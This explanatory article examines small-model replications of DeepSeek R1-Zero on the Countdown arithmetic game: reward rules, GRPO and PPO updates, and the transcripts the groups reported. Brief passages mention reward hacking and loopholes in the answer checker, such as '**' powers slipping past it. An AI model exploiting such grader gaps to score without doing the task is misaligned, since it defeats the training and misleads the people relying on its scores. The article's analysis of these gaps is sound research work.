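# Small-model replications of R1-Zero on the Countdown arithmetic game, and what the training changed

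## What were these experiments trying to reproduce?

In January 2025 several groups tried to reproduce, at much smaller scale and cost, an experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They trained small language models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, and these had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The groups rewarded their models mainly for correct equations and gave them no worked solutions. They reported that the models learned to abandon a failed combination, propose another and check the result. By DeepSeek's account, its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had picked up similar habits from reinforcement learning alone.

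### Base models, instruct models and reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to continue text from sources such as web pages and books, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Most developers then train the base model on pairs of requests and good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. This produces an instruct model, which follows instructions and answers in a chat format.

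Both kinds of model produce text by sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same prompt can give different responses on different tries.

Reinforcement learning uses that variety. The trainer samples responses to a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, in Science News, describes a simple version in which a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The trainer doesn't show the model how to reach the answer. The update works only on text the model has sampled, so it cannot reinforce a habit that never appears in the samples.

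### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward was based on whether the final answer was correct and how the response was formatted. The team prompted the model to reason before answering but deliberately did not ask for reflection or any particular strategy, because they wanted to see what the training would produce on its own.

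During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, averaged over 16 sampled responses per question. The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives a final accuracy of 77.9%. But other groups set out to reproduce DeepSeek's claim that reflection, in which the model revisits earlier steps, and the exploration of alternative approaches had arisen spontaneously during training.

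The best-known evidence is a single transcript from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." After writing that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step, it returns to the original equation and squares both sides, as it did the first time. The printed excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so it doesn't show whether restarting helped.

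A second piece of evidence was that the average response on the training problems grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek described this as the model learning to use more "thinking time".

The meaning of "aha moment" changed between the two versions, from something the model does to a word it uses. In January 2025, the term referred to the phase in which the model learned to spend longer on a problem by re-evaluating its initial approach. In September, Guo and colleagues characterised it by a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during reflections.

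The counts behind the second definition are in the DeepSeek-AI Team's supplement of the same title (2025). Three people drew up a list of ten reflective words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their combined count rose five- to sevenfold over training. This does not show that reflection became denser, because the responses were also growing, and a longer text contains more of almost any word. "But" and "however" also have many uses unrelated to reflection. The pattern for "wait" alone is harder to explain by length, since the word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

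### The rules of Countdown

The game comes from the numbers round of a television show. *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) explains that contestants receive six numbers from a set that holds 1 to 10 twice plus 25, 50, 75 and 100, and must reach a random target between 101 and 999, or get as close as they can. Language-model researchers use a smaller and stricter version, usually with three or four numbers. The player may use +, −, × and ÷, but must use each number exactly once and hit the target exactly.

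*Mini-R1* (Schmid, 2025), one of the small replications, gives 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 = 65 as a sample correct answer for the numbers 19, 36, 55 and 7 and the target 65. One way to find it is to start by adding all four numbers, which gives 117, or 52 too many. Changing a plus sign to a minus lowers the total by twice the number after it, so the subtracted numbers must add up to 26, as 7 and 19 do.

That shortcut works only for sums and differences. A solver without it has to search. It can pick two numbers, replace them with the result of an operation, and repeat until one number remains. Four numbers contain six pairs, and four operations on each pair give 24 possible first steps. There are then 12 possible steps with three numbers left and 4 with two left, for a total of 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, the figure in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025). Starting with three numbers gives 48 paths.

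This count takes subtraction and division in one order only. If the solver may also try 7 − 19 alongside 19 − 7, each pair has six operations and the totals rise. The same multiplication covers longer lists:

| Numbers given | Paths, one order for − and ÷ | Paths, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 108 |
| 4 | 1,152 | 3,888 |
| 5 | 46,080 | 233,280 |
| 6 | 2,764,800 | 20,995,200 |

Many paths lead to the same value because the solver can subtract 7 either before or after adding 36. Of the 1,152 paths for 19, 36, 55 and 7, 18 end at 65 by a hand count, and all 18 are the sum above in a different order. A path picked at random would therefore succeed about once in 64 tries. With 14, 70 and 80 and the target 85, only one of the 48 paths works: 80 + 70 ÷ 14.

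Checking an answer takes three small calculations and a quick comparison of the numbers used with the numbers given. The comparison is necessary because an answer can misuse the numbers even when its arithmetic is correct. Schmid's example of the television game correctly reaches 952 from 25, 50, 75, 100, 3 and 6, but a strict checker would reject it because it uses the 3 three times.

Finding a solution becomes harder relative to checking one as the list of numbers grows. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), which still uses the six-number game to test language models, notes that deciding whether a Countdown puzzle has a solution is NP-complete in general. No known method stays fast on every puzzle as more numbers are added, but checking a proposed solution remains easy.

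### Why the game suits small experiments

Reinforcement learning needs many problems and a reliable score for each response. For Countdown, a short program can generate as many puzzles as needed, and another can check that a response uses each number once and evaluates to the target. Training therefore doesn't require a human grader or a grading model whose mistakes the trained model could learn to exploit.

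According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. Schmid used far less compute, training a 3-billion-parameter instruct model for about six hours on four H100s. His run followed TinyZero, an earlier run by Jiayi Pan.

Competition mathematics would have been a risky choice at this scale. DeepSeek's early attempts, described in the supplement, used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek advised others to start from large models. One exception in the supplement is Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, compared with 7.9% for its instruct version. So a small model can still improve, and what it already knows probably matters a lot.

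To play Countdown, a model only needs to know how to add, subtract, multiply and divide modest numbers. The rest is mostly search, so failures are easier to interpret than failures on AIME, where a model may not know the relevant theorem. Retrying and checking are also easy to spot in the text, because every attempt is an equation whose value either matches the target or does not. But the task is narrow. A habit that helps in a game of trial and error may not help in a proof, and Schmid described his run as a specific task rather than general reasoning.

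### Stream of Search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already used Countdown to study search in language models by training them on examples. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, they asked whether a model learns more from solutions alone or from the full search for them. They wrote 12 deliberately imperfect search programs, ran them on four-number puzzles with targets from 10 to 100, and recorded every step as text, including the dead ends.

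*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example of the format, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search begins with 2 × 5 = 10, which reaches the target but leaves the 3 unused. It then tries 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7, and both miss. The search goes back to the start and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 and 1. It goes back once more, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and finishes with 5 + 5 = 10. A conventional training example would contain only the last two equations.

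Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 puzzles each. The first model's training data gave only the shortest route to each answer. The second model's data consisted of the recorded searches, about 57% of which reached a solution, so it contained far fewer correct answers. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the other solved 25.73%. For the search model, a puzzle counts as solved if the right path appears in the generated text.

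They then trained the search model further on feedback about its own attempts. The improved versions solved 36% of the training puzzles that the search programs had left unsolved, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve. The reward-driven part of the recipe therefore existed before R1-Zero. But the model had already seen backtracking in half a million training texts before it was trained on rewards, so its backtracking was unsurprising. R1-Zero and the small Countdown runs had no such demonstrations during reinforcement learning, though their starting models may have seen similar material earlier, in text from the web. According to the supplement on DeepSeek's model, some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the data as a whole included a significant volume of reasoning traces.

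Stream of Search also named the moves in a search, two of which recur throughout the later work. Backtracking means returning to an earlier point to try another branch. In a model's free text, this appears as retrying, where the model abandons one combination and proposes another within the same response. A goal check compares the current value with the target, and in free text this appears as self-verification.

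### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that a model "had an aha moment" on Countdown may be making any of three claims, each of which requires separate evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model uses phrases such as "wait", "recheck" or "let me try again" more often after training. Counting these phrases in samples from the starting model and the trained model is enough to test this, as long as the count is adjusted for changes in response length.

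A stronger claim is that training produced new behaviour, meaning that the trained model retries or checks its work and the starting model did not. Reflective phrases are not reliable evidence of this. A response to the puzzle above might read "55 + 36 + 7 − 19 = 79, too high; 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 = 65", which contains a check and a retry but no reflective phrase. Another might read "Wait, let me recheck" and then repeat the first equation unchanged. To establish new behaviour, a researcher has to examine the equations from both models equally carefully, with enough samples from the starting model to catch habits it shows only occasionally.

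The third claim is that training made existing behaviour succeed more often. On this account, the starting model already retried now and then, but its second attempts were no better than its first, or it checked its sums and accepted wrong ones. After training, more of those retries end in a valid equation. Testing this requires comparing how often responses with retries end correctly before and after training, on puzzles of similar difficulty. A rise in overall accuracy is not enough, because the model could have become better at guessing right the first time.

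DeepSeek's evidence supports some of the three claims better than others. The word counts support the claim about phrases, subject to the reservation about length. The transcript shows one restart by one intermediate version of the model, which does not establish that the base model never did the same. The AIME scores show that something in the model's reasoning became much more successful, but not that reflection caused the improvement.

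## What exactly was rewarded, and how did the reward change the model?

Reinforcement learning can only favour outputs that receive different scores, so any claim about what these runs taught the models depends on the scoring rule. The best-known Countdown runs rewarded format as well as correct answers, and the format reward mattered a good deal early in training. R1-Zero also had a format reward, for placing reasoning inside designated tags, and it carried the same weight as the reward for correct answers. The usual summary leaves this out and says the models were rewarded only for right answers. *DeepSeek-R1* does the same in its introduction, where it says the reward depended "solely" on correct final answers.

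### TinyZero's three-level rule

*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication by the research group Sea AI Lab, which trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on TinyZero's version of Countdown. A program scored each response 0 if it could not extract an answer, 0.1 if the answer was in the right format but wrong, and 1 if the answer was in the right format and correct.

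TinyZero used the same rule. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, do not mention it in the project's README, but it is in their scoring code. Volcengine's *动手复现 DeepSeek-R1-Zero 顿悟时刻*, a Chinese walkthrough of how to reproduce the aha moment, reprints the file. The code works in five steps:

1. It takes the last line of the response and extracts the text between the last pair of answer tags on that line. If there is no such pair, the score is 0.
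2. It lists the whole numbers in the extracted text and compares them with the given numbers. The two lists must match exactly, so a missing, repeated or invented number fails.
3. It checks that the text contains only digits, spaces, brackets, decimal points and the four arithmetic signs.
4. It evaluates the text as a line of Python code. The character check comes first because otherwise the program could end up running whatever code the model wrote.
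5. It compares the result with the target and gives 1 if they differ by less than 0.00001, which allows for rounding in divisions.

An answer that fails at any of steps 2 to 5 scores 0.1. If the numbers are 19, 36, 55 and 7 and the target is 65, the answer 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 scores 1. The answer 55 + 36 + 7 − 19 uses the right numbers but equals 79, so it scores 0.1. Writing "55 + 36 − 7 − 19 = 65" also scores 0.1, because the code counts the 65 as a fifth number.

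An empty pair of answer tags is enough to earn the 0.1 for a "well-formed" answer, and an equation that misses the target by 1 earns no more than that. A correct equation scores 0 if the model adds a comment on a new line after it, because the code reads only the last line. The character check also has a small loophole. It allows two asterisks in a row, which Python evaluates as a power, although the rules of Countdown don't allow powers.

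A response needs very little text to get full marks. In a training log that Volcengine published, the numbers are 84, 54 and 66 and the target is 96. The model restates the task in one sentence, then answers 84 − 54 + 66. It tries no other combination and does not check the sum. It also puts the answer inside the thinking tags instead of after them, but the scoring code does not check those tags and marks the response correct.

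### Mini-R1's separate rewards

In Mini-R1, Schmid trained the model on separate rewards for format and correctness, each either 1 or 0. To earn the format reward, a response had to contain the reasoning, a closing thinking tag, a line break and then the answer in its own tags, with nothing after it. The correctness reward used nearly the same checks as TinyZero.

A response therefore earned 2 if it was both correct and well formatted, 1 if it was only one of the two, and 0 if it was neither. A wrong answer in the right format got half the maximum, compared with a tenth in TinyZero. The 84 − 54 + 66 response, which had a correct equation in the wrong format, would also have earned 1.

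Schmid's test cases for the scoring code show how little the reasoning counted. In one, the reasoning is three dots, and the response still gets full marks. The response also gets full marks in a case where the reasoning contains 55 + 36 − 19 + 7, which equals 79, but the answer tags contain the correct 55 + 36 − 7 − 19.

### Other versions of the rule

Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1 have since become common for Countdown. *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.countdown*, from the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, calls them "the standard GRPO convention" (GRPO is the training algorithm explained below). AReaL, another training system, uses the same 0.1 and 1 as defaults in its example *LLM Training for the Countdown Numbers Game*. *See Every Block Once* (2026) still gives 0.1 to an extracted expression even if it uses the wrong numbers.

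The scoring of wrong answers varies. *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026) gives the 0.1 reward only if an answer uses the right numbers but misses the target. Oumi (2025), a training library, uses TinyZero's checker almost unchanged but sets the default score for a wrong answer to 0. Only correct answers then earn a reward, as in the usual summary, so a run that uses a version of TinyZero's checker does not necessarily reward format.

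Some experiments really did reward only correct answers. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) used TinyZero's 327,680 training puzzles and gave 1 for a correct equation and 0 for anything else. The rules compare as follows, assuming for Mini-R1 that any response with a readable answer also has the required layout:

| Run | Correct | Right numbers, wrong result | Wrong numbers | No readable answer |
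|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TinyZero* | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mini-R1 (Schmid) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can learn the format without a separate reward for it, because a program can mark an answer correct only if it is in the tags. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a larger replication, used a plain 1-or-0 reward. With a suitable prompt, its base model already usually formatted its responses well, and it quickly became more reliable with training. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* concluded that complicated reward functions were unnecessary and could leave room for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

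### What the prompt already supplied

The prompt also steered the format. TinyZero's prompt for base models, which Volcengine and Oumi reproduce, starts by describing a conversation in which an assistant reasons before answering. The user then asks for an equation, such as one that makes 88 from 11, 76 and 1, and tells the assistant to show its work in thinking tags and put the final answer in answer tags. The prompt includes (1 + 2) / 3 as an example answer.

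TinyZero's prompt then begins the assistant's reply with "Let me solve this step by step." and an opening thinking tag, and the model continues from there. R1-Zero's template also describes thinking and answer tags, but it ends where the assistant's reply begins. Neither prompt includes an instruction to retry or check.

The prompts did not fully match what the checkers accepted. TinyZero's prompt says that each number "can only be used once", which does not clearly require the model to use all of them. With 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, the answer 2 × 5 fits that wording but scores only 0.1, because the checker requires every number. PyTorch's version would accept it. The example answer in Mini-R1's prompt ends in "= 1", so it would fail the number check. A model that copied the example's style would get the format reward but not the correctness reward, and it could learn to leave off the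 equals sign only from the scores.

### One GRPO update

Both Mini-R1 and the Sea AI Lab run used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. For each puzzle, the trainer samples a group of responses from the current model and scores them. Mini-R1 used groups of 8, and R1-Zero used groups of 16. The trainer then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response did than the rest of its group:

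advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards in the group spread around their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A response's advantage is positive if its reward was above the group mean and negative if it was below.

The trainer then raises the probability of each token in a response, given the text before it, if the response's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A larger advantage produces a larger change. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that every token in a response gets the same advantage. The update therefore does not distinguish the step that found the solution from the false starts before it. GRPO as DeepSeek defined it also divides by response length, which separately affects how long responses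 become.

Two further terms keep the changes small. R1-Zero's trainer sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches for successive updates, so by the last batch the model differed from the version that wrote the responses. GRPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding changes beyond a set ratio. If the limit is 20% and a token in a good response had a probability of 0.20, raising it above 0.24 brings no further gain.

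The other term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Schmid first gave this penalty a weight of 0.04, and his runs became unstable after around 150 steps. He then reduced the weight to 0.001 and halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

### A worked example

Suppose a model produces eight responses to one puzzle. One is correct, five are well-formed but wrong, and two have no readable answer. Under TinyZero's rule, the rewards total 1.5, with a mean of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of about 0.310. The correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.1875) ÷ 0.310, or about +2.62. Under Mini-R1's rule, the rewards total 7, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.599.

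| Response | Number in group | TinyZero reward | Advantage | Mini-R1 reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +2.62 | 2 | +1.88 |
| Well-formed but wrong | 5 | 0.1 | −0.28 | 1 | +0.21 |
| No readable answer | 2 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | −1.46 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by 8. Some software divides by 7, which would shrink every advantage here by about 6% without changing any signs. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.

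TinyZero's rule discourages all seven unsuccessful responses, and the unreadable ones more strongly. Mini-R1's rule mildly encourages the five well-formed wrong answers, including the arithmetic that led to them, as it does whenever unreadable responses outnumber correct ones. TinyZero's rule would encourage well-formed wrong answers only if there were more than nine unreadable responses for every correct one, which is impossible in a group of eight that contains a correct answer.

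Now suppose the puzzle is too hard and none of the group's eight responses is correct, but six are well-formed. TinyZero gives those six a reward of 0.1 and the other two a reward of 0, so the mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. The well-formed responses have an advantage of about +0.58 and the other two about −1.73. Training therefore pushes the model towards the format at full strength, even though no response solved the puzzle.

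The small size of the 0.1 makes no difference here, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0, as in Mini-R1, or of 0.01 and 0 would give the same advantages, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that trainers usually add to avoid dividing by zero. The size of the 0.1 matters only when a reward of 1 appears in the same group. Under a rule that rewards only correct answers, all eight responses would score 0, so all the advantages would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

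At the start of training, the model often produces no correct response to a puzzle, and many responses break the format, so much of what it learns early is the format. Liu and colleagues found that the format reward dominated their Countdown run until step 88, and that responses became much shorter during that time. Schmid reported that his model had learned the format by about step 50.

After that, the choice of rule hardly matters. If all eight responses are well-formed and one is correct, the correct one has an advantage of about +2.65 and the others about −0.38, whether the two scores are 1 and 0.1, 2 and 1, or 1 and 0. The usual summary is then accurate in practice, since the scores differ only by correctness. If every response in a group is well-formed but wrong, the group has no effect apart from the drift penalty.

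### How PPO differs

TinyZero's training script used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO trains a second model, called the value model or critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. With these predictions, PPO can give different advantages to different tokens in the same response.

The scoring code attaches the reward to the last token. In PPO's simplest setting, without a drift penalty, the advantage at each earlier point is the final reward minus the value model's prediction there. For example, a correct response to the puzzle with 14, 70 and 80 and the target 85 earns a reward of 1. If the value model predicts 0.3 at the start of that response, the first tokens have an advantage of 0.7. If the prediction rises to 0.9 once the model has written 80 + 70 ÷ 14 = 85, the remaining tokens have an advantage of only 0.1.

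That extra detail is useful only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. DeepSeek-AI argues that the outcome of a long response is hard to predict, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. The value model is also usually about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when the setting that controls how the advantages combine the predictions with the final reward was left at its usual default. PPO nearly caught up when that setting was tuned.

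PPO also changes how strongly a group without correct answers pushes towards format, because it does not divide by the spread within each group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that trainers often rescale advantages, but usually across a whole batch. If a batch consists of the two groups above, the standard deviation across all 16 responses is about 0.228 under TinyZero's rule. Dividing by this reduces the gap between well-formed and unreadable responses in the unsuccessful group from 2.31 to 0.44, so a single correct answer elsewhere in the batch shrinks the format signal by about four-fifths. The worked example therefore fits the Sea AI Lab run and Mini-R1 better than it fits TinyZero.

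### What none of the rules rewarded

None of these rules rewards retrying, checking a result, writing more or using a particular phrase. TinyZero's checker checks only the final equation, and Mini-R1's also checks the arrangement of the tags. An answer found on the first attempt scores the same as one found on the tenth. Length affects the score only indirectly, because the trainer cuts responses off at a fixed limit (1,024 tokens in Schmid's example settings), and a response cut off before it gives an answer scores 0.

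Training can still make retrying more common. One successful response from Schmid's run, for the puzzle with 14, 70 and 80, tries 80 − 70 = 10 and 80 ÷ (70 ÷ 14) = 16, and computes 80 − 70 ÷ 14 = 75 twice, before reaching 80 + 70 ÷ 14 = 85. If the other responses in its group mostly failed, GRPO would make the whole response more likely, including the dead ends and the phrase "Let me correct my approach". It would also make a sensible check less likely if the check appeared in an unsuccessful response.

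These accidents tend to cancel out over many puzzles. Retrying becomes more common if responses that contain it usually score above their group's average, as they will when a second attempt succeeds after the first fails. A phrase that doesn't help can also spread if it tends to appear in responses that succeed for other reasons.

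## What did TinyZero, Mini-R1 and similar runs report?

TinyZero and the runs modelled on it reported that small language models learned to try several combinations and check each one. In the runs with published success rates, the models ended up solving roughly 50% to 60% of their Countdown puzzles. An automatic checker produced those rates, but the evidence for retrying and checking was much more limited, just a handful of transcripts, mostly of successful responses. Those transcripts contain real retries and checks, but also repeats of earlier attempts, arithmetic errors and correct solutions that the model rejected.

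### TinyZero

Jiayi Pan, a researcher at Berkeley, announced TinyZero in a thread on X on 24 January 2025. He and five colleagues also released their code and training logs. In the README, they claimed that a 3-billion-parameter base model "develops self-verification and search abilities all on its own", and that anyone could watch this happen for less than $30.

The team trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models of up to 1.5 billion parameters needed only one GPU, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed two. The larger models learned to reason, but the smallest did not. According to *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, in Tom's Hardware, the model first produced what the team called "dummy" answers, then began to revise its answers and search for solutions. In one example, it proposed an answer, then checked and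 revised it several times until it was right.

Pan reported that PPO, GRPO and PRIME all worked. PRIME learns to score the intermediate steps of a response as well as its result. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) later ran TinyZero's code at Stanford for *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They chose PPO because it was stable across more settings, but described performance with other algorithms as "anecdotally similar". The choice of algorithm probably matters less than the reward for the final equation, which all of them use.

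Pan also found that instruct models learned faster than base models, but both ended at about the same level. The instruct models may have learned faster partly because they could already follow formatting instructions.

On the team's other task, multiplication, the model learned instead to split the product into easier parts and add them up, as a person might work out 23 × 47 as 23 × 40 + 23 × 7 = 920 + 161 = 1,081. It didn't search, and it didn't need to, since multiplication has a procedure that leads straight to the answer. Most players have no such procedure for Countdown, so it helps to try other combinations. This result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning gave these models a general tendency to reflect. The training seems to have strengthened whatever worked on each task, though the team tested only these two.

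TinyZero's early README included the line "Paper's on it's way!", but no paper appears to have followed. In a later copy, RepoMind's *Jiayi-Pan / TinyZero*, a notice about a different project, Adaptive Parallel Reasoning, replaces that line. Neither version gives a success rate, the number of training steps or any sample responses, so readers have to get the results from the thread and the logs. People have still copied the project more than 1,500 times on GitHub, according to RepoMind.

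### Mini-R1

Schmid published Mini-R1, a tutorial with code, six days after Pan's announcement. He randomly drew 50,000 puzzles, each with three or four numbers, from the dataset Pan had released and set aside a tenth for testing.

Mini-R1 started from an instruct model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whereas R1-Zero started from a base model. Schmid chose the instruct model because it already followed the prompt's format, which made the aha moment easier to show. But the replies it was trained on may already have contained checks and corrections, so Mini-R1 can't show that rewards alone produce these habits. TinyZero's base-model runs are better evidence for that, though they are far less well documented.

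Three of the four H100 GPUs handled training, and the fourth generated responses. Each step took 45 to 60 seconds. The six-hour run covered 450 steps and used 24 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 101,000 for R1-Zero. A single L4, a much smaller and cheaper GPU, was too slow to be practical. Each step took over 20 minutes on it, even with two responses per puzzle instead of eight, so 450 steps would have taken more than six days.

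Schmid summarised the run's progress at four points:

| Step | Puzzles solved | What the responses looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | no figure | correct format |
| 100 | about 25% | reasoning in words |
| 200 | about 40% | beginning to list combinations |
| 450 | about 50% | still listing combinations |

The success rate rose by 15 percentage points in the 100 steps before the listing style appeared and by only 10 in the 250 steps after. Most of the measured improvement came while the model was still reasoning in words. Schmid gave no success rate for the untrained model, so the total gain is unknown. He also gave no separate score for the puzzles he had set aside.

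### nanoAhaMoment and two later runs

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues at McGill University built a third version, *nanoAhaMoment*, to be easier to read and run. They put the whole training program in a single file, without a reinforcement learning library, and designed it to run on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They named TinyZero and Mini-R1 as their inspiration. Their trained model solved about 60% of Countdown puzzles.

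According to McGill-NLP's *Model Card for nano-aha-moment-3b*, the group trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Pan's dataset, using 64 responses per update. The drift penalty had a weight of 0.001, as in Mini-R1. The only available figure for training time, under 10 hours, comes from a third-party listing, SourcePulse's *nano-aha-moment by McGill-NLP*. The 60% is best read as a rough figure because a "full evaluation suite" was still on the project's to-do list.

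Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO for 250 steps, sampling four responses per puzzle. Its accuracy began to climb at around step 30 and also reached about 60%. Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B reached only 30% under the same training.

Lian's setup in *Reinforcement Learning is all you need* (2025) was mostly the same as Schmid's. He trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, used a similar prompt, and rewarded format and correctness separately. But he trained for longer (850 steps) and sampled only two responses per puzzle.

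| Run | Starting model | Algorithm | Steps | Countdown puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TinyZero* | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5B to 7B | PPO, GRPO, PRIME | – | – |
| Mini-R1 (Schmid) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 450 | about 50% |
| nanoAhaMoment (Kazemnejad and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B base | GRPO | – | about 60% |
| Stanford run (Gandhi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B base | PPO | 250 | about 60% |
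| Lian | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 850 | – |

A dash means the README, model card or paper gives no figure. The percentages can't be used to rank the runs, because a score on a mix of three- and four-number puzzles depends heavily on the share of three-number ones, which are easier. Neither Schmid nor the McGill group reported separate scores for the two. The runs also used different numbers of responses per update, so 100 steps in one run may amount to much more training than 100 steps in another.

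Lian reported scores on other tests instead of Countdown. The trained model beat the untrained one on four out of five, including grade-school word problems, general reasoning puzzles and professional-level questions. On the word problems it scored 69.7%, compared with 60.9% for the untrained model with the same prompt. But the untrained model scored 66.3% with a different prompt, which reduces the gain from nearly nine points to about three. When the scoring required a strict answer format, changing the prompt alone raised the untrained model's score from 29.3% to 55.0%. Scores on these tests clearly depend on how a model lays out its answer, which is one of the things the Countdown reward trains.

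There were other small replications. Liu and colleagues noted in early February 2025 that several projects, using models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters, had reported an aha moment within days of R1-Zero's release, typically along with longer responses. Not all of the replications used Countdown. In *Reproduce Deepseek R1-zero Aha Moment*, GangLuo (2025) published sample problems from a run at Microsoft, and these are general mathematics problems.

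### "Hey, wait": reasoning in words

Schmid printed eight successful responses from Mini-R1, five from the first 200 steps and three from later steps. In one of the early ones, the numbers are 1, 21 and 90, the target is 68, and the solution is 90 − 21 − 1.

The model starts with 21 − 90 = −69 and 90 + 1 = 91 and rejects both. It then computes 90 − 21 = 69 and writes that this is closer but still not 68. Subtracting the remaining 1 would solve the puzzle, but the model switches to multiplication. It computes 90 × 1 = 90 and rejects subtracting 21 because the result would not be close to 68, although it would be 69 again. It then tries 90 + 21 = 111, which is too high. Next it writes 90 ÷ 1 + 21 − 7, although 7 is not one of the given numbers, and rejects it because of a "division by 7" that the expression doesn't contain.

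The model then returns to 90 − 21 and proposes adding the 1, which would make 70. It breaks off and writes, "Hey, wait on re-evaluating I will subtract 21 from 90". It then subtracts the 1 instead, as 90 − (21 + 1), and gets 68.

Here the reflective phrase came with a real change, as the model was about to add the 1 and subtracted it instead. But we can't tell from the transcript whether the phrase caused the change. The route was also wasteful, because the model had been one step from the answer since its third calculation.

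In another early response, the model at first rejects a correct solution. The numbers are 59, 80 and 66 and the target is 45. The model computes 80 − 66 + 59 and gets 73, which is too high. It then adds 59 and 66 to get 125 and writes that subtracting 80 would give 45, but rejects this with the reason that "80 is too large to fit well with this". It computes 73 three more times, each time with the same terms reordered or bracketed differently, before it returns to (59 + 66) − 80 and accepts it.

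This response would score high on a count of reflective phrases because it includes "Hmm", "let me try a different approach" and "still not 45". But it contains only two distinct combinations, both found in the first few sentences. After that, the model only repeats itself or reverses its own mistake.

The response to a four-number puzzle goes wrong at a different point. The model has to make 50 from 61, 4, 94 and 21. It adds 94 and 21 to get 115 and correctly works out that it must subtract 65, which it has to make from 61 and 4. It tries 61 − 4 = 57 but never 61 + 4. After trying negative numbers and decimals, it ends up with (94 − 61) + (21 − 4), a rearrangement of the solution it missed, (94 + 21) − (61 + 4).

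### "Too low": reasoning by list

From about step 200, Mini-R1's responses look quite different. For the numbers 39, 16 and 55 and the target 78, the model restates the task, announces that it will try different combinations and writes three lines:

- 55 + 39 − 16, worked out as 84 − 16 = 68, with the verdict "too low"
- 55 + 16 − 39, worked out as 71 − 39 = 32, also "too low"
- 55 − 16 + 39, worked out as 39 + 39 = 78, with the verdict "this works"

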